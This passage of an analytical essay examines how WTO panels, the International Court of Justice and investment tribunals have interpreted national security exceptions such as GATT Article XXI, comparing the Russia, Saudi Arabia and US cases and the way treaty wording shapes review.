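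These figures show serious harm to Ukraine, but they are weaker evidence of what caused it or why Russia acted. Russia introduced its first transit rules only in November 2014, so the rules cannot explain most of that year's fall. Ukraine's exports were also shrinking in all its markets at the time. The failure to recover in 2017 is stronger evidence of the rules' effect, but Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen say only that the 2016 rules likely caused it.

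Their stronger evidence is the choice of goods. The 2016 ban covered the listed foods and anything else subject to customs duty. Wallpaper carried a duty of at least 15%, so Ukraine could not send it across Russia to Kazakhstan without special permission. Steel pipe for oil and gas pipelines was duty-free if it had a heavy concrete coating, but other pipe in the same customs category was not. Railway passenger coaches were subject to duty if their top speed was between 140 and 250 kilometres an hour, but not if they were faster. It is hard to see how the slower coaches could have threatened Russia if the faster ones did not.

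Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen conclude that the measures had no plausible link to security and that Russia chose the goods with tariff revenue in mind. They estimate that eleven of Ukraine's main exports to Kazakhstan would have brought in at least $70 million in duties at 2013 volumes. But they also say that such sums may be negligible for Russia, and that a ban on dutiable goods had the advantage of covering most of the traffic. Such wide coverage fits an aim of hurting Ukraine's economy during a conflict. They point out that the panel did not address whether weakening an enemy's economy counts as protecting one's own security. If it does, duty status was a crude but workable way to choose the goods.

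They also argue that a real security measure would have been a complete ban, or at least a ban on goods chosen for security reasons, and that sending lorries on a detour through Belarus makes little sense as protection. The detour added about 600 kilometres to the journey from Kyiv to Astana. This argument is less convincing because, as they acknowledge, the controls at the Belarusian border may have been better. It would also be odd for a trade agreement to treat a total embargo as better evidence of good faith than a partial restriction.

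Governments often have both security and commercial motives for a measure. Russia's decree of January 2016 gave its aims as "economic security and national interests" in cargo transit. The panel's test does not require that security be the main purpose of a measure, or that the state would have adopted it for security reasons alone. A state in a genuine conflict can therefore pursue commercial aims against its opponent with little legal risk, as long as the measure has some believable connection to the conflict. The test is much better at catching a government that has no security reason at all.

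Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen would have liked the panel to use its power to request information, and perhaps to apply a stricter test of necessity, but they accept that its findings fit the legal design of Article XXI.

### What if the state withholds the evidence?

A panel needs facts to judge good faith, but paragraph (a) of Article XXI lets a state withhold them on security grounds. Russia relied on this paragraph to argue that nobody could require it to explain its actions beyond what it had said in its first written submission and opening statement. Ukraine replied that Russia could not use paragraph (a) to escape its burden of proof under paragraph (b). It added that Russia had not notified other members of any of the measures. The 1982 guidelines call for such notice, but they are themselves subject to paragraph (a).

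The WTO panel did not settle the argument. It could decide the case from UN resolutions and other public facts, so it never had to say what would have happened without them. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen find this understandable, because Russia might have abandoned the proceedings if pressed. But Ukraine, like the United States, complained that the panel had made Russia's case for it.

The problem will be harder in a dispute with less public evidence. Under the panel's sliding scale, a government must explain its interests in more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict, which is also when it is most likely to have information it wants to keep secret. Suppose a government learns from a secret source that a country with which it has normal relations is planning sabotage, and restricts trade in response. It would have to explain its interests in detail, but the details might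 expose the source, and paragraph (a) allows the government to withhold them. The panel would then have to accept a bare assertion or rule against a state that may have had a good reason.

Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen discuss two views of what a panel should do. Isabelle Van Damme argues that letting a state meet its burden of proof just by invoking paragraph (a) of Article XXI would "considerably undermine a complainant's right of defense". Michael Hahn suggested in 1991 that a panel should make every effort to obtain the facts, and that a state that still refuses to provide them could lose the protection of Article XXI.

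Hahn's view fits the wording better. Under paragraph (a), nothing in the agreement requires a state to hand over sensitive information, but the paragraph does not say that a state that keeps silent has proved its case. The objection is that if silence means losing, the agreement in effect requires disclosure. A panel could reduce this problem by asking the state at least to explain why it is withholding evidence, and to argue its case from what it can reveal. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen also propose that members consider peer review or outside security experts. The panel in this case had special procedures for confidential business information, but Russia would hardly have submitted military intelligence under rules made for commercial secrets.

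### When a state may act, and how

Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues argue that panels look more at when a state may act than at what it does. They start from the same problem. Whether there is an emergency may depend on privileged information that the state does not want to share, so even the "when" question is less objective than it looks. They also argue that national security is too vague a concept to judge a measure by, so a panel has to know which specific aim the state is pursuing. Otherwise, they warn, there will be false positives and false negatives, because the same tariff can protect a country's security or just its producers.

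Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues use economic theory to show why the specific aim matters. Suppose a small country is worried about its supply of chips. If it wants a larger chip industry, a subsidy to producers is better than a tariff, because it raises output without making chips more expensive for buyers. If it wants to depend less on imports, a tariff is better, because it both raises domestic production and reduces demand. In their simple example, domestic supply is *p*/2 and demand is *a* − *p*/2, where *p* is the price and *a* is a constant. A tariff of *t* cuts imports by *t*, while a subsidy of *s* cuts them by only *s*/2, so the subsidy has to be twice as large to reduce imports by the same amount. They want panels to ask whether a measure has a rational connection to its stated aim, meaning that it contributes to that aim.

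This approach would have made it harder to rule in Russia's favour. Securing the border might explain the detour through Belarus but not the ban on dutiable goods. Enforcing the food ban would explain the rules on listed foods but not those on wallpaper. Putting economic pressure on Ukraine would explain all the measures, but Russia would then have had to argue openly that such pressure protects its essential security interests.

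The main reply is that a panel testing means will substitute its own judgment for the state's. USTR's *Third Party Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2018) bases this argument on the word "considers", and the 2019 panel agreed with it about necessity. In practice, a government may also have to act quickly on incomplete intelligence, and three trade experts examining the measure years later will know less than it did about the threat and the alternatives.

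This reply is persuasive against letting a panel choose the best instrument. A panel that told a government it should have used a subsidy instead of a tariff would be deciding what was necessary, which Article XXI(b) leaves to the state. The reply is much less persuasive against asking the state to name its aim and show that the measure could serve it. The Russia–Traffic in Transit panel already required an explanation of the state's interests and a plausible link to the measure, though it asked very little of Russia on both points. A later panel could ask for more without deciding what was necessary, but Article XXI(a) would still limit how much it could find out.

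## How have later panels applied the test?

Later panels have asked governments for little more explanation of their aims than the 2019 panel asked of Russia, but they have been much stricter about what counts as an emergency. WTO panels have since ruled on the security exception in six more reports, one on Saudi Arabia in 2020 and five on the United States in December 2022. All six concerned the emergency clause. The United States lost its five cases because the panels found no emergency, while Saudi Arabia proved there was one but still lost part of its case.

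### Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar

On 5 June 2017, Saudi Arabia cut diplomatic and consular relations with Qatar, ended all trade, closed its borders and ports to Qatar and ordered Qatari nationals to leave. It accused Qatar of supporting terrorism, which Qatar denied. Several other governments in the region took similar action.

The dispute that reached the WTO was about pirated television. beIN, a Qatari company, held exclusive rights to show major sports events across the Middle East and North Africa. In August 2017, a pirate service called beoutQ began rebroadcasting beIN's programmes, sometimes only seconds behind the originals. Official measures against showing sympathy for Qatar prevented beIN from getting a Saudi lawyer to take the matter to court, and the Saudi authorities did not prosecute the pirates.

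Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, whose emergency clause is identical to the GATT's. The panel in *Saudi Arabia – Measures Concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) first found that Saudi Arabia had breached the agreement by keeping beIN out of its civil courts and by not applying criminal penalties to beoutQ. It then set out the 2019 tests as four steps, asking whether there was an emergency, whether the measures were taken during it, whether the state had adequately explained its security interests, and whether the measures were plausibly linked to the emergency. Both governments accepted these steps, but Saudi Arabia refused to engage with Qatar's evidence and, having invoked the exception, asked the panel to stop.

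The panel found an emergency mainly because of the break in relations. It noted that governments now seldom cut diplomatic ties, even during armed conflicts, and do so only in a severe crisis. It treated the accusations of terrorism as further evidence that the crisis concerned security, without deciding whether they were true. Qatar and Japan objected that this reasoning was circular, since a government could create an emergency by breaking off relations and then cite that emergency to justify the break. The panel did not have to answer this objection, because Qatar had challenged the treatment of beIN, not the break itself. A future panel would have to answer it if a country challenged the embargo that came with such a break.

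Saudi Arabia described its security interests as protecting its people, territory and institutions from terrorism and extremism. Qatar argued that this was too abstract for a dispute so far from war. The objection had a good basis in the 2019 ruling, which required more detail the further a situation was from armed conflict. The panel was the first that could have applied this heavier burden in a crisis without fighting, but it saw no reason to demand more precision. It said the requirement was "not a particularly onerous one" because its main purpose was to provide a benchmark for testing the measures.

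The panel then applied the minimum plausibility test to each breach separately. Saudi Arabia had expelled Qataris and banned them from entering, so the panel found it "not implausible" that the country would also stop its law firms from dealing with them. The panel compared the measure with Saudi Arabia's policy of ending all contact with Qataris, and did not ask how keeping a sports broadcaster out of court would protect against terrorism.

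The failure to prosecute beoutQ did not pass even this light test. Saudi prosecutors could have charged the pirates without anyone in the country having to deal with beIN. The panel therefore found that the failure to prosecute had no factual connection with the break in relations, according to a commentary published by the Washington International Trade Association (WITA). The piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries, and Brazil told the panel it could not see how letting a copyright pirate operate would protect any country's security. Saudi Arabia had weakened its position by telling the panel that it had not taken anyone's copyright works to protect its security. The failure to prosecute is still the only measure that has failed the plausibility test.

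Saudi Arabia appealed the panel's report on 28 July 2020, after the Appellate Body had lost its quorum. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void, because it blocks the report but can't lead to a decision. According to *Ad Hoc Appeal Arbitration under DSU Article 25* (2020), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, Qatar proposed that arbitrators hear the appeal instead. Gulf leaders ended the rift at a summit in AlUla in January 2021. Egypt Independent later reported that Saudi Arabia had withdrawn its appeal and Qatar had suspended its request for adoption. According to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), Qatar gave notice in April 2022 that it had agreed to end the dispute and not seek adoption. The report therefore binds nobody, though a later panel used it for comparison.

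### The American steel and aluminium tariffs

In 2018, the United States imposed extra duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium under Section 232, a law that allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. It exempted some suppliers, including Australia, Brazil and South Korea, and for a time charged 50% on steel from Türkiye. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each brought a complaint. The same three panelists heard all four disputes, according to the WTO's report on Türkiye's complaint, *United States – Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*.

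*The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2*, a 2023 post on the same blog, traces how the United States changed its position. The United States first argued that the panels had nothing to review, and at the first hearing, in October 2019, it did not mention any emergency. In a later written submission, it said that public information about the tariffs could be understood to relate "most naturally" to the emergency clause. In September 2020, it told the panels that an emergency could include a danger arising in commercial relations.

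The United States made the fullest version of this argument at the end of the second hearing, in USTR's *Closing Statement of the United States of America* (2021). It argued that the world's excess steel capacity, the amount plants could produce beyond what customers would buy, was larger than ever before. It said that without immediate action, American producers might lose the ability to supply the country in a national emergency. It cited statements from the G7, the G20's steel forum and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development to show that other governments were also worried.

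The complainants objected that this argument came late, but the panels considered it. They held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in gravity. The US Commerce Department had justified the tariffs by citing the displacement of American metal by imports, the resulting harm to the industry, and excess capacity worldwide. The panels treated the first two as domestic problems. They considered excess capacity an international problem, but saw that governments were discussing it in the usual forums and saw no crisis serious enough to affect relations between states. Third World Network reported that all four panels reached the same conclusion on Article XXI and recommended that the United States bring its measures into line with its obligations.

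The WTO panel that heard China's complaint said only that it did "not find" an emergency on the evidence and arguments submitted, which left open whether one existed. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* suggests that the United States might have won if it had made its argument earlier and more clearly. This seems doubtful, because more evidence about excess capacity would still have shown a long-running economic problem that governments were trying to solve together. Sweden's 1975 argument for its shoe quotas would probably fail for the same reason.

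Invoking Article XXI still shielded the United States from China's claims under the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, which governs temporary protection against surges in imports. The panel held that this agreement did not apply because the United States had acted under the security exception. A security defence can therefore keep a measure outside another set of rules even when the defence itself fails.

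### Labels on goods from Hong Kong

In June 2020, China's legislature imposed a national security law on Hong Kong after a year of mass protests. The next month, President Trump determined by executive order that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough to be treated separately from China, and he declared a national emergency under US law. As a result, goods made in Hong Kong had to be marked in the United States as products of China instead of Hong Kong.

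Hong Kong, which is a WTO member in its own right, complained in October 2020. Its commerce secretary said only about 0.1% of its total exports were affected. Chaisse and Olaoye (2023) conclude in their case note on the ruling, *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, that Hong Kong mainly wanted to defend its status as a separate customs territory.

In the WTO's *United States – Origin Marking Requirement* (2022), the panel first had to decide whether Article XXI(b) ruled out any review, as the United States argued. It found that the grammar did not fit this reading, whereas the 2019 panel had accepted that the grammar could fit and rejected the reading on other grounds.

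The United States argued that a single clause runs from "which it considers" to the end of each subparagraph. But subparagraph (iii) begins with "taken", and the United States agreed that this word describes "action", since an interest cannot be "taken" in that sense. "Action" comes before "which it considers", so subparagraph (iii) refers back to a word outside the clause. The panel added that "considers" already goes with "necessary". Making it govern "taken" as well would require adding words to the treaty.

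Subparagraphs (i) and (ii) begin with "relating to", which in English could describe either the action or the security interests. The panel compared the French and Spanish texts, which have the same legal force as the English. The French text puts a colon between the chapeau and the list. The Spanish text uses *relativas*, a feminine plural that agrees with *medidas* (measures) but not with the masculine *intereses* (interests). The United States suggested that the Spanish wording might be a translation error, but the panel disagreed because the drafters had had several chances to correct it.

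The panel thought this text was clear enough when read with its context and the agreement's purpose, and it examined the drafting history only to confirm its conclusion. Chaisse and Olaoye write that the panel's interpretation did not consider that history, but this is true only in that the interpretation does not depend on it.

The panel examined the final charter of the International Trade Organization, which supports its reading well. The charter, adopted in Havana in March 1948, allowed security measures "where such action" related to nuclear materials or military supply, or "is taken in time of war or other emergency". According to its minutes, the committee changed the wording to show more clearly that the subparagraphs referred to "action" and not to "interests". The change came a few months after the GATT was adopted, so it is not direct proof of what the GATT's drafters meant. But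 it is better evidence than the American delegation's private vote of July 1947, because many governments took part.

The panel also answered the hardest passage in the 1947 debate, where the American delegate said nobody could claim that a member acting under the exception was violating the charter. The delegate then described an action that caused harm "even though not in conflict with the terms" of the exception. The panel inferred that other actions could conflict with those terms, and that someone would have to decide which ones did. The United States had also argued that the 1949 vote against Czechoslovakia was an agreement among members on what Article XXI means. The panel rejected this because the vote had settled a dispute about one country's export licences.

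The panel on the US labelling rule for Hong Kong goods concluded that Article XXI(b) is "not entirely self-judging", the same result the 2019 panel reached, but with a stronger basis in the text. It then found that the rule treated Hong Kong's goods less favourably than those of other members, so the United States needed to show that there was an emergency.

### What counts as a breakdown in relations

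The 2022 panel changed the definition of an emergency in two ways. It read the English text together with the French and Spanish, which refer to serious international tension, and decided that an emergency is a situation "of the utmost gravity", in effect a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states. This seems stricter than the 2019 definition, which included heightened tension and general instability. But the panel also declined to require that an emergency always involve defence or public-order interests, although it expected that defence matters would normally arise. It added that an emergency between other countries could still affect the state that relied on it.

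The panel compared its task to reading a thermometer, with friendly relations at one end of the scale and a complete breakdown at the other. It considered only how the events had affected relations between governments, not whether China had in fact undermined freedom in Hong Kong.

Many governments were concerned about Hong Kong. Canada and the European Union shared American worries about its autonomy, and the European Union told the panel it saw significant signs of an emergency. Twenty-one governments signed a statement on attacks on the press. Some countries had suspended extradition treaties or restricted exports of sensitive equipment.

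The evidence of normal relations outweighed this, and much of it came from the United States itself. A 2021 State Department report listed continuing agreements with Hong Kong on tax, parcel delivery and air services, and noted that Hong Kong still belonged to 24 international bodies separately from China. A 2020 US sanctions law expressly excluded restrictions on imports of goods from Hong Kong. Tariffs on the newly labelled goods did not change. The panel contrasted this with the armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine and with Saudi Arabia's complete break with Qatar. It found no emergency, so it did not examine America's security interests or how a label might protect them.

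### Is the threshold now too high?

In 2019, a common worry was that the definition of an emergency was too easy to meet. Since 2022, critics have made the opposite complaint. Chaisse and Olaoye think the Hong Kong ruling seems to set a high threshold, and doubt that the United States could have met it even with better evidence. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* argues that the steel rulings limit the exception to cases where a government has no other choice, and ignore that a government might need to take security measures while still cooperating with others.

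This criticism points to a real incentive problem. If a government restricts one kind of trade and keeps talking to the other side, those choices count as evidence against its defence, whereas cutting all ties would support it. A trade agreement should not encourage governments to take the more drastic course.

The Hong Kong panel answered that political, economic and social tensions are common and that governments mostly manage them within their treaties. If tensions of any size counted, an exception for the gravest circumstances would apply to ordinary politics. The panel also said that an emergency need not amount to war, and in the Saudi case a state proved one without any fighting.

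The earlier rulings suggest that some continuing cooperation need not defeat a claim. Ukraine showed that trade continued along parts of its border with Russia, and Qatar pointed to international forums in which it still worked with Saudi Arabia. Neither fact changed the result, because other evidence of a crisis was strong. In the Hong Kong case, a panel could reasonably have given little weight to an agreement on parcels, but there would still have been no rupture to weigh against the remaining evidence.

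The threshold is therefore high but can be met, and it makes sense for a clause that names war as its main example. But it leaves out serious threats between countries that still have working relations, such as sabotage or economic pressure by a major trading partner. Unless such a threat falls under the provisions on nuclear materials or military supply, a government would have to argue that relations were close to collapse. That might be untrue, and the government might not want to say it publicly.

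### The cases compared

No panel appears to have ruled on Article XXI since December 2022. A panel reported in January 2026 on American clean-energy tax credits. Although that case concerned industrial rivalry with China, the United States relied entirely on the GATT's exception for public morals rather than Article XXI, as the American Society of International Law explains in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*. The United States lost and appealed on 24 February 2026, according to the South Centre's *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026).

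| Case | Measure | Claimed emergency | Result of the defence | What happened to the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019) | Limits on the transit of Ukrainian goods | Conflict with Ukraine from 2014 | Succeeded at every step | Members adopted it in April 2019 |
| Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights (2020) | Keeping beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers | Break with Qatar from June 2017 | Succeeded at every step | Saudi Arabia appealed; Qatar later agreed not to seek adoption |
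| Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights (2020) | Not prosecuting broadcast piracy | Break with Qatar from June 2017 | Failed on minimum plausibility | As above |
| US – Steel and Aluminium Products (four reports, 2022) | Duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium | Global excess capacity | Failed: no emergency | The United States appealed into the void in January 2023 |
| US – Origin Marking Requirement (2022) | "China" labels on goods from Hong Kong | Loss of freedom and autonomy in Hong Kong | Failed: no emergency | The United States appealed into the void in January 2023 |

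Defences have failed mostly because the panel, judging objectively, found no emergency, and seldom because of the good-faith tests. This happened in five of the seven reports, and only Saudi Arabia's defence of its failure to prosecute failed at a later step. The count slightly overstates the pattern because the same three people decided all four steel cases. The American measures might also have failed on good faith had the panels reached that question. Even so, a government's best chance of defeating a security defence has been to dispute the emergency. This supports the complaint by Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues that panels concentrate on when a state may act.

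No panel has decided a case on subparagraph (i) or (ii), which cover fissionable materials and military supply. Neither requires an emergency, and the Hong Kong panel observed that they describe areas of action and do not depend on how grave a situation is. A state that could bring its measure under one of them would avoid the emergency test that the United States failed five times. It would still have to show a close and genuine link between the measure and the listed subject. No panel has decided how close that link must be for goods with both civilian and military buyers.

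## How does the wording of a clause change what a court can review?

Article XXI combines the phrase "which it considers" with a closed list of circumstances, and the WTO panels relied on both to decide what they could review. Other treaties have only one of these features, or neither, and some add a sentence about what a tribunal must find. Rulings by courts and arbitrators on several such clauses show how much difference a few words make. The table lists the clauses from most to least reviewable.

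| Clause | Operative words | What judges have reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| US treaties with Iran (1955) and, in similar terms, Nicaragua (1956) | Measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests" | Everything, including necessity |
| GATT Article XXI(b) | Action "which it considers necessary", with three listed circumstances | Whether a listed circumstance exists; good faith and plausibility |
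| France–Djibouti convention on criminal cases (1986) | A state may refuse help if it "considers" that helping is "likely to prejudice" its security or other essential interests | Good faith, and whether the state's reasons fit the clause |
| US–Colombia trade agreement (2006), main text | Measures "that it considers necessary" to protect "its own essential security interests" | Good faith and plausibility |
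| The same agreement, footnote 2 | A tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" | Good faith and plausibility, despite the footnote |
| India–Singapore agreement (2005) | Security decisions "shall be non-justiciable" | No known ruling |

### When the treaty says only "necessary"

The older American treaties of friendship and commerce do not mention the state's own opinion of whether a measure is necessary. Disputes under two of them reached the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for cases between states, and each time the Court decided that question for itself.

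In 1986, the Court ruled on American support for rebels in Nicaragua and on the trade embargo of 1985. It reasoned that it could judge necessity because the 1956 friendship treaty "speaks simply of 'necessary' measures", while Article XXI of the GATT protects action that a state "considers necessary". The trade news service SUNS (1986) reported that the Court held that "no evidence at all" showed how Nicaragua's policies threatened essential American security interests, so it could not find the embargo necessary.

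Governments and tribunals have cited that comparison ever since, but the Court was not interpreting the GATT. It used Article XXI only to show what the friendship treaty lacked, and did not say whether a tribunal could review a "considers" clause for good faith. The GATT panel's silence on the American security claim over the same embargo does not answer that question either, because the panel's terms of reference, reprinted in GATT (1986), kept it from judging the claim.

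The Court took the same approach in the 2003 Oil Platforms case, which concerned American attacks on Iranian oil installations in the Gulf. It said a measure must do more than "tend to protect" security interests, and that necessity is not "purely a question for the subjective judgment" of the state.

The fullest application is the ICJ's *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023). In 2012, a US executive order froze all assets of Iran's government and financial institutions within US jurisdiction. The United States first argued that the treaty's security exception put Iran's complaint about the order outside the Court's jurisdiction. The Court rejected this in 2019, holding that the clause was only a possible defence on the merits. The United States then asked the Court for substantial deference and said the freeze was a response to Iran's support for terrorism, arms trafficking and ballistic missiles.

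The Court put the burden of proof on the United States. It was willing to assume "a certain margin of discretion" but required more than assertions. It noted that the United States had justified the freeze in the order by citing the financial practices of Iranian banks, weak controls on money laundering and the risk to the international financial system, without mentioning security. Iran had argued that necessity includes proportionality, but the Court did not need to decide that point. *Separate opinion of Judge Iwasawa* agrees that the United States had not proved necessity, and refers to the alternatives reasonably available to a state and known to it at the time.

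The United States would probably have done much better under the 2019 WTO panel's plausibility test. Freezing a hostile government's money is a plausible way to limit its spending on missiles, and Russia passed that test after saying far less about its aims. The United States lost because it had to prove that the freeze was necessary.

The judgment also bears on the scope of subparagraph (ii) of Article XXI(b), which no WTO panel has decided. The treaty with Iran has a similar clause, which exempts measures "regulating the production of or traffic in arms", and traffic in other materials to supply a military establishment. The United States argued that the freeze qualified because it would help contain Iran's arms trade. The ICJ held that the clause covers only a state's regulation of its own arms production and traffic, or of arms exports to and imports from the other party, and not measures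 meant only to affect the other party's arms indirectly. A WTO panel might read subparagraph (ii) more broadly, since Article XXI uses the looser phrase "relating to" instead of "regulating". But the ruling shows that a court can read a military exception narrowly even when the government has a real military concern.

### What "considers" changes

A dispute over a criminal file brought the word "considers" before the Court. In November 2004, Djibouti asked France for the record of its investigation into the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who had died in Djibouti. The two countries' convention let a state refuse if it considered that helping was likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. A French investigating judge refused, explaining that the file contained declassified intelligence documents and that sending it would endanger France's fundamental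 interests and its agents.

In the ICJ's *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), the Court accepted that France had "a very considerable discretion" but held that it still had to use it in good faith. The Court therefore checked that the proper French authority had made the decision and that its reasons were of a kind the convention allowed. It did not ask whether disclosure would have harmed France. The Court noted that the investigating judge had not explained why France could not send a redacted version of the file. France gave its explanation only in court, saying that material from some 25 intelligence notes ran through the whole record. The Court still upheld the refusal. *Declaration of Judge Keith* called the Court's power to examine the reasons "very limited".

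France did lose on a different article, which required a state to give reasons for any refusal. The French ambassador's letter had said only that France was unable to comply. The ICJ found a breach, and added that even citing the relevant article would not have been enough, since "some brief further explanation was called for". An explanation lets the refusing state show its good faith, and may help the other state change its request to avoid the problem. But the convention did not make the right to refuse depend on giving reasons, so Djibouti still did not get the file.

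A court can therefore enforce a duty to explain quite strictly, even where it hardly questions the security judgment itself, because whether a government gave reasons is a matter of fact that the word "considers" does not affect. The weakness in the 1986 convention was that France faced only minor consequences for failing to explain.

When the United States cited the Djibouti case in its defence, the Court replied in 2023 that the verb "consider" had given France more discretion than the treaty with Iran gave the United States.

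### What happens without a list?

After the ICJ's rulings, the United States changed its treaties. Its newer agreements protect measures that a state "considers necessary", as Article XXI does, but many leave out that article's three listed circumstances, which concern war, arms and nuclear materials. The exception in the US–Colombia agreement, for example, covers any measure that a party considers necessary to protect its own essential security interests.

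*The United States' Stance on the Joint Statement Initiative on Electronic Commerce*, by Ivarsson, Anguita Cedillo and Phan, traces the security exception through American free trade agreements from 1985 to 2018 and finds that the clause moved further and further from Article XXI. In July 2024, most of the governments negotiating WTO rules on electronic commerce backed a text that simply applied Article XXI. The United States did not, and its ambassador cited the security exception. The paper attributes this to American isolationism, but the WTO rulings may be a simpler explanation, since panels had by then decided five cases against the United States on the wording of Article XXI.

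Under a clause without a list of qualifying circumstances, the steel panels would have had no reason to look for an emergency, and the United States would only have needed to show, in good faith, that the tariffs could plausibly protect its ability to supply itself with steel in a crisis.

A treaty can also include a list that barely limits the exception. The Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement on energy trade and investment, lets a state take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, "including those" relating to military supply or taken in time of war. The word "including" suggests that military supply and war are only examples. A government could therefore argue that the exception covers a measure that fits neither example, which the GATT's wording does not allow.

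### A footnote against review

The US–Colombia agreement goes further in a footnote that also appears in the US–Peru agreement. Under the footnote, if a party invokes the security exception in arbitration, "the tribunal or panel hearing the matter shall find that the exception applies". Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Angel Samuel Seda and Others v. Colombia* (2024) describes the footnote as striking because it suggests a barrier to judicial review.

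*Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* (2024) tested the clause. It is an award by a tribunal at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), where foreign investors bring claims against governments. In 2016, Colombian prosecutors began proceedings to confiscate land near Medellín where a group of Americans were developing a hotel and housing complex. A convicted drug trafficker had owned the land until 2004, and it then changed hands at least ten times in about three years. The investors began their case in January 2019. Colombia first invoked the security exception three years later, in its last written submission before the hearing. The tribunal allowed this because the clause sets no deadline.

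Colombia argued that the footnote left the tribunal nothing to decide. The United States, the other party to the agreement, supported this reading and said that only the two governments could police each other's good faith. When asked what an investor could do about an arbitrary use of the exception, the American representative had no specific process in mind but suggested that the investor could turn to its home government.

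The tribunal disagreed and reviewed Colombia's good faith. It reasoned that the words "for greater certainty" introduce an explanation of the clause, not an additional rule, and that a tribunal that "shall find" something must still make a finding. It also pointed to treaties that exclude review outright. India and Singapore had agreed in 2005 that security decisions "shall be non-justiciable", and Colombia had accepted the same formula in a 2009 declaration with India. The tribunal was unwilling to leave investors without protection unless the text clearly required it.

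Some of these arguments are weaker than others. Colombia's declaration with India came three years after it signed the agreement with the United States, so it cannot show which formulas Colombia had in mind in 2006. The United States was not a party to either Indian text. The tribunal also accepted that the footnote calls for a finding with "a defined outcome", which is hard to reconcile with a review that might reach the opposite result. Völkerrechtsblog's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* argues that the tribunal conceded that states are free to exclude review, but then set an unattainable threshold for doing so.

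The biggest problem with the tribunal's reading is that it gave the footnote no effect. The tribunal borrowed the plausibility test from the 2019 WTO panel, which had applied it to a clause with no such footnote. That panel rejected Russia's reading of Article XXI because it would have left the article's list without effect, and the same principle counts against the tribunal's reading. The negotiating minutes give the tribunal some support because they make only one side's position clear. An American delegate said plainly that use of the exception was "not subject to court review", but the Colombian remarks were mostly about the GATT. Even so, the critics' reading of the text is better, and another tribunal could well agree with them, since one investment award does not bind the next.

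Colombia won the case anyway. The investors complained that Colombia had first described fighting organised crime as a public welfare objective and only later as an essential security interest. This resembles the relabelling that the 2019 panel warned against, but the ICSID tribunal accepted that a criminal investigation can uncover new facts and raise new concerns. It also considered that security can include economic stability and the environment. It found a plausible link between the confiscation and the fight against drug trafficking, and left Colombia's courts to decide whether the investors had bought in good faith.

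The investors had also argued that the exception let Colombia keep the land but did not excuse it from paying for it. The tribunal replied that on that reading the clause would have almost no effect, because a state that expropriates unlawfully usually has to pay compensation rather than return the property. It dismissed the whole claim.

### Same words, opposite results

Tribunals can reach different results under the same wording, as they did in the claims over Argentina's economic collapse of 2001 and 2002. Several American companies sued under the same treaty, which allowed measures "necessary for" public order or the protection of essential security interests. The tribunals agreed that the clause was not self-judging. In 2005, one rejected Argentina's defence against a claim by CMS, an investor in gas pipelines. In 2006, another excused Argentina for the worst period of the crisis in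 a claim by LG&E, which had invested in gas distribution. Argentina also largely succeeded in 2008 against Continental Casualty, an insurer.

The tribunals reached different results because of what they added to the treaty. The CMS tribunal applied the necessity defense from customary international law, which excuses a state only if its action was "the only way" to meet a grave and imminent danger and the state had not contributed to the situation. Few governments in a financial crisis could pass that test. The LG&E tribunal thought that an attack on a country's economic foundation could be as severe as a military invasion, and the Continental Casualty tribunal allowed the government a margin of appreciation.

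A committee that reviewed the CMS award in 2007 criticised it for merging the treaty clause with the customary rule of necessity, but left most of the award in place. The committee explained that customary necessity excuses a breach, while an act covered by the treaty clause is not a breach at all. Drafters who write only "necessary" therefore risk a tribunal applying a much stricter test than they intended.

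The outcomes of two awards against India match the treaty wording more closely. Both cases arose after India cancelled a satellite spectrum contract, partly for military reasons, but the investors sued under different treaties. Deutsche Telekom's treaty allowed restrictions "to the extent necessary" for essential security interests. Its tribunal promised some deference and did not require India to prove that cancellation was the only way to protect those interests, but India still lost. The treaty in the Devas case required only that a measure be "directed to" protecting such interests. A majority of that tribunal accepted India's defence for the 60% of the spectrum that the majority considered reserved for military and similar uses, and rejected it for the rest. The looser wording helped India, though the two tribunals may also have weighed the same evidence differently.

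*The Institutions of Exceptions* (Arato, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on text alone. It argues that exceptions clauses have worked well in trade law and badly in investment law because of the institutions around them. In trade disputes, governments sue each other in a centralised system, and the loser must change its future conduct. In investment disputes, private companies sue before tribunals formed for a single case and seek compensation for past losses. The contradictory Argentine awards support this argument.

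### Three choices that set a clause's reach

Drafters first decide whether the state or a court judges what is necessary. If a clause says only "necessary", the state has to prove to a court that its measure was necessary. Changing the wording to "it considers necessary" means the state just has to give an honest and believable account of why it thought so, and it usually wins.

Drafters also decide whether to list the circumstances in which a state may act. With a closed list, a court can check whether one of those circumstances exists without second-guessing the government's view of its own security. At the WTO, such a list has been the most effective limit on the exception in practice. Without one, a clause that lets a state take action it "considers" necessary leaves a court little to review beyond good faith.

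Finally, drafters decide whether a tribunal may review a security decision at all. After Seda, a government that wants to exclude review would be wise to say so explicitly, as India has done. Even India's wording may not exclude all review, because it stops a tribunal from reviewing "the merits" of a security decision, and an investor could argue that a decision made in bad faith was never a security decision.

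## What happens when a state refuses to accept review?

A government can refuse to accept a court's ruling even when a treaty clause specifies what the court may review. The United States lost all five of its Article XXI cases at the WTO in December 2022. It blocked the rulings, kept its measures, and has since asked the other members to agree that panels should never review such a claim again.

### An appeal that nobody can hear

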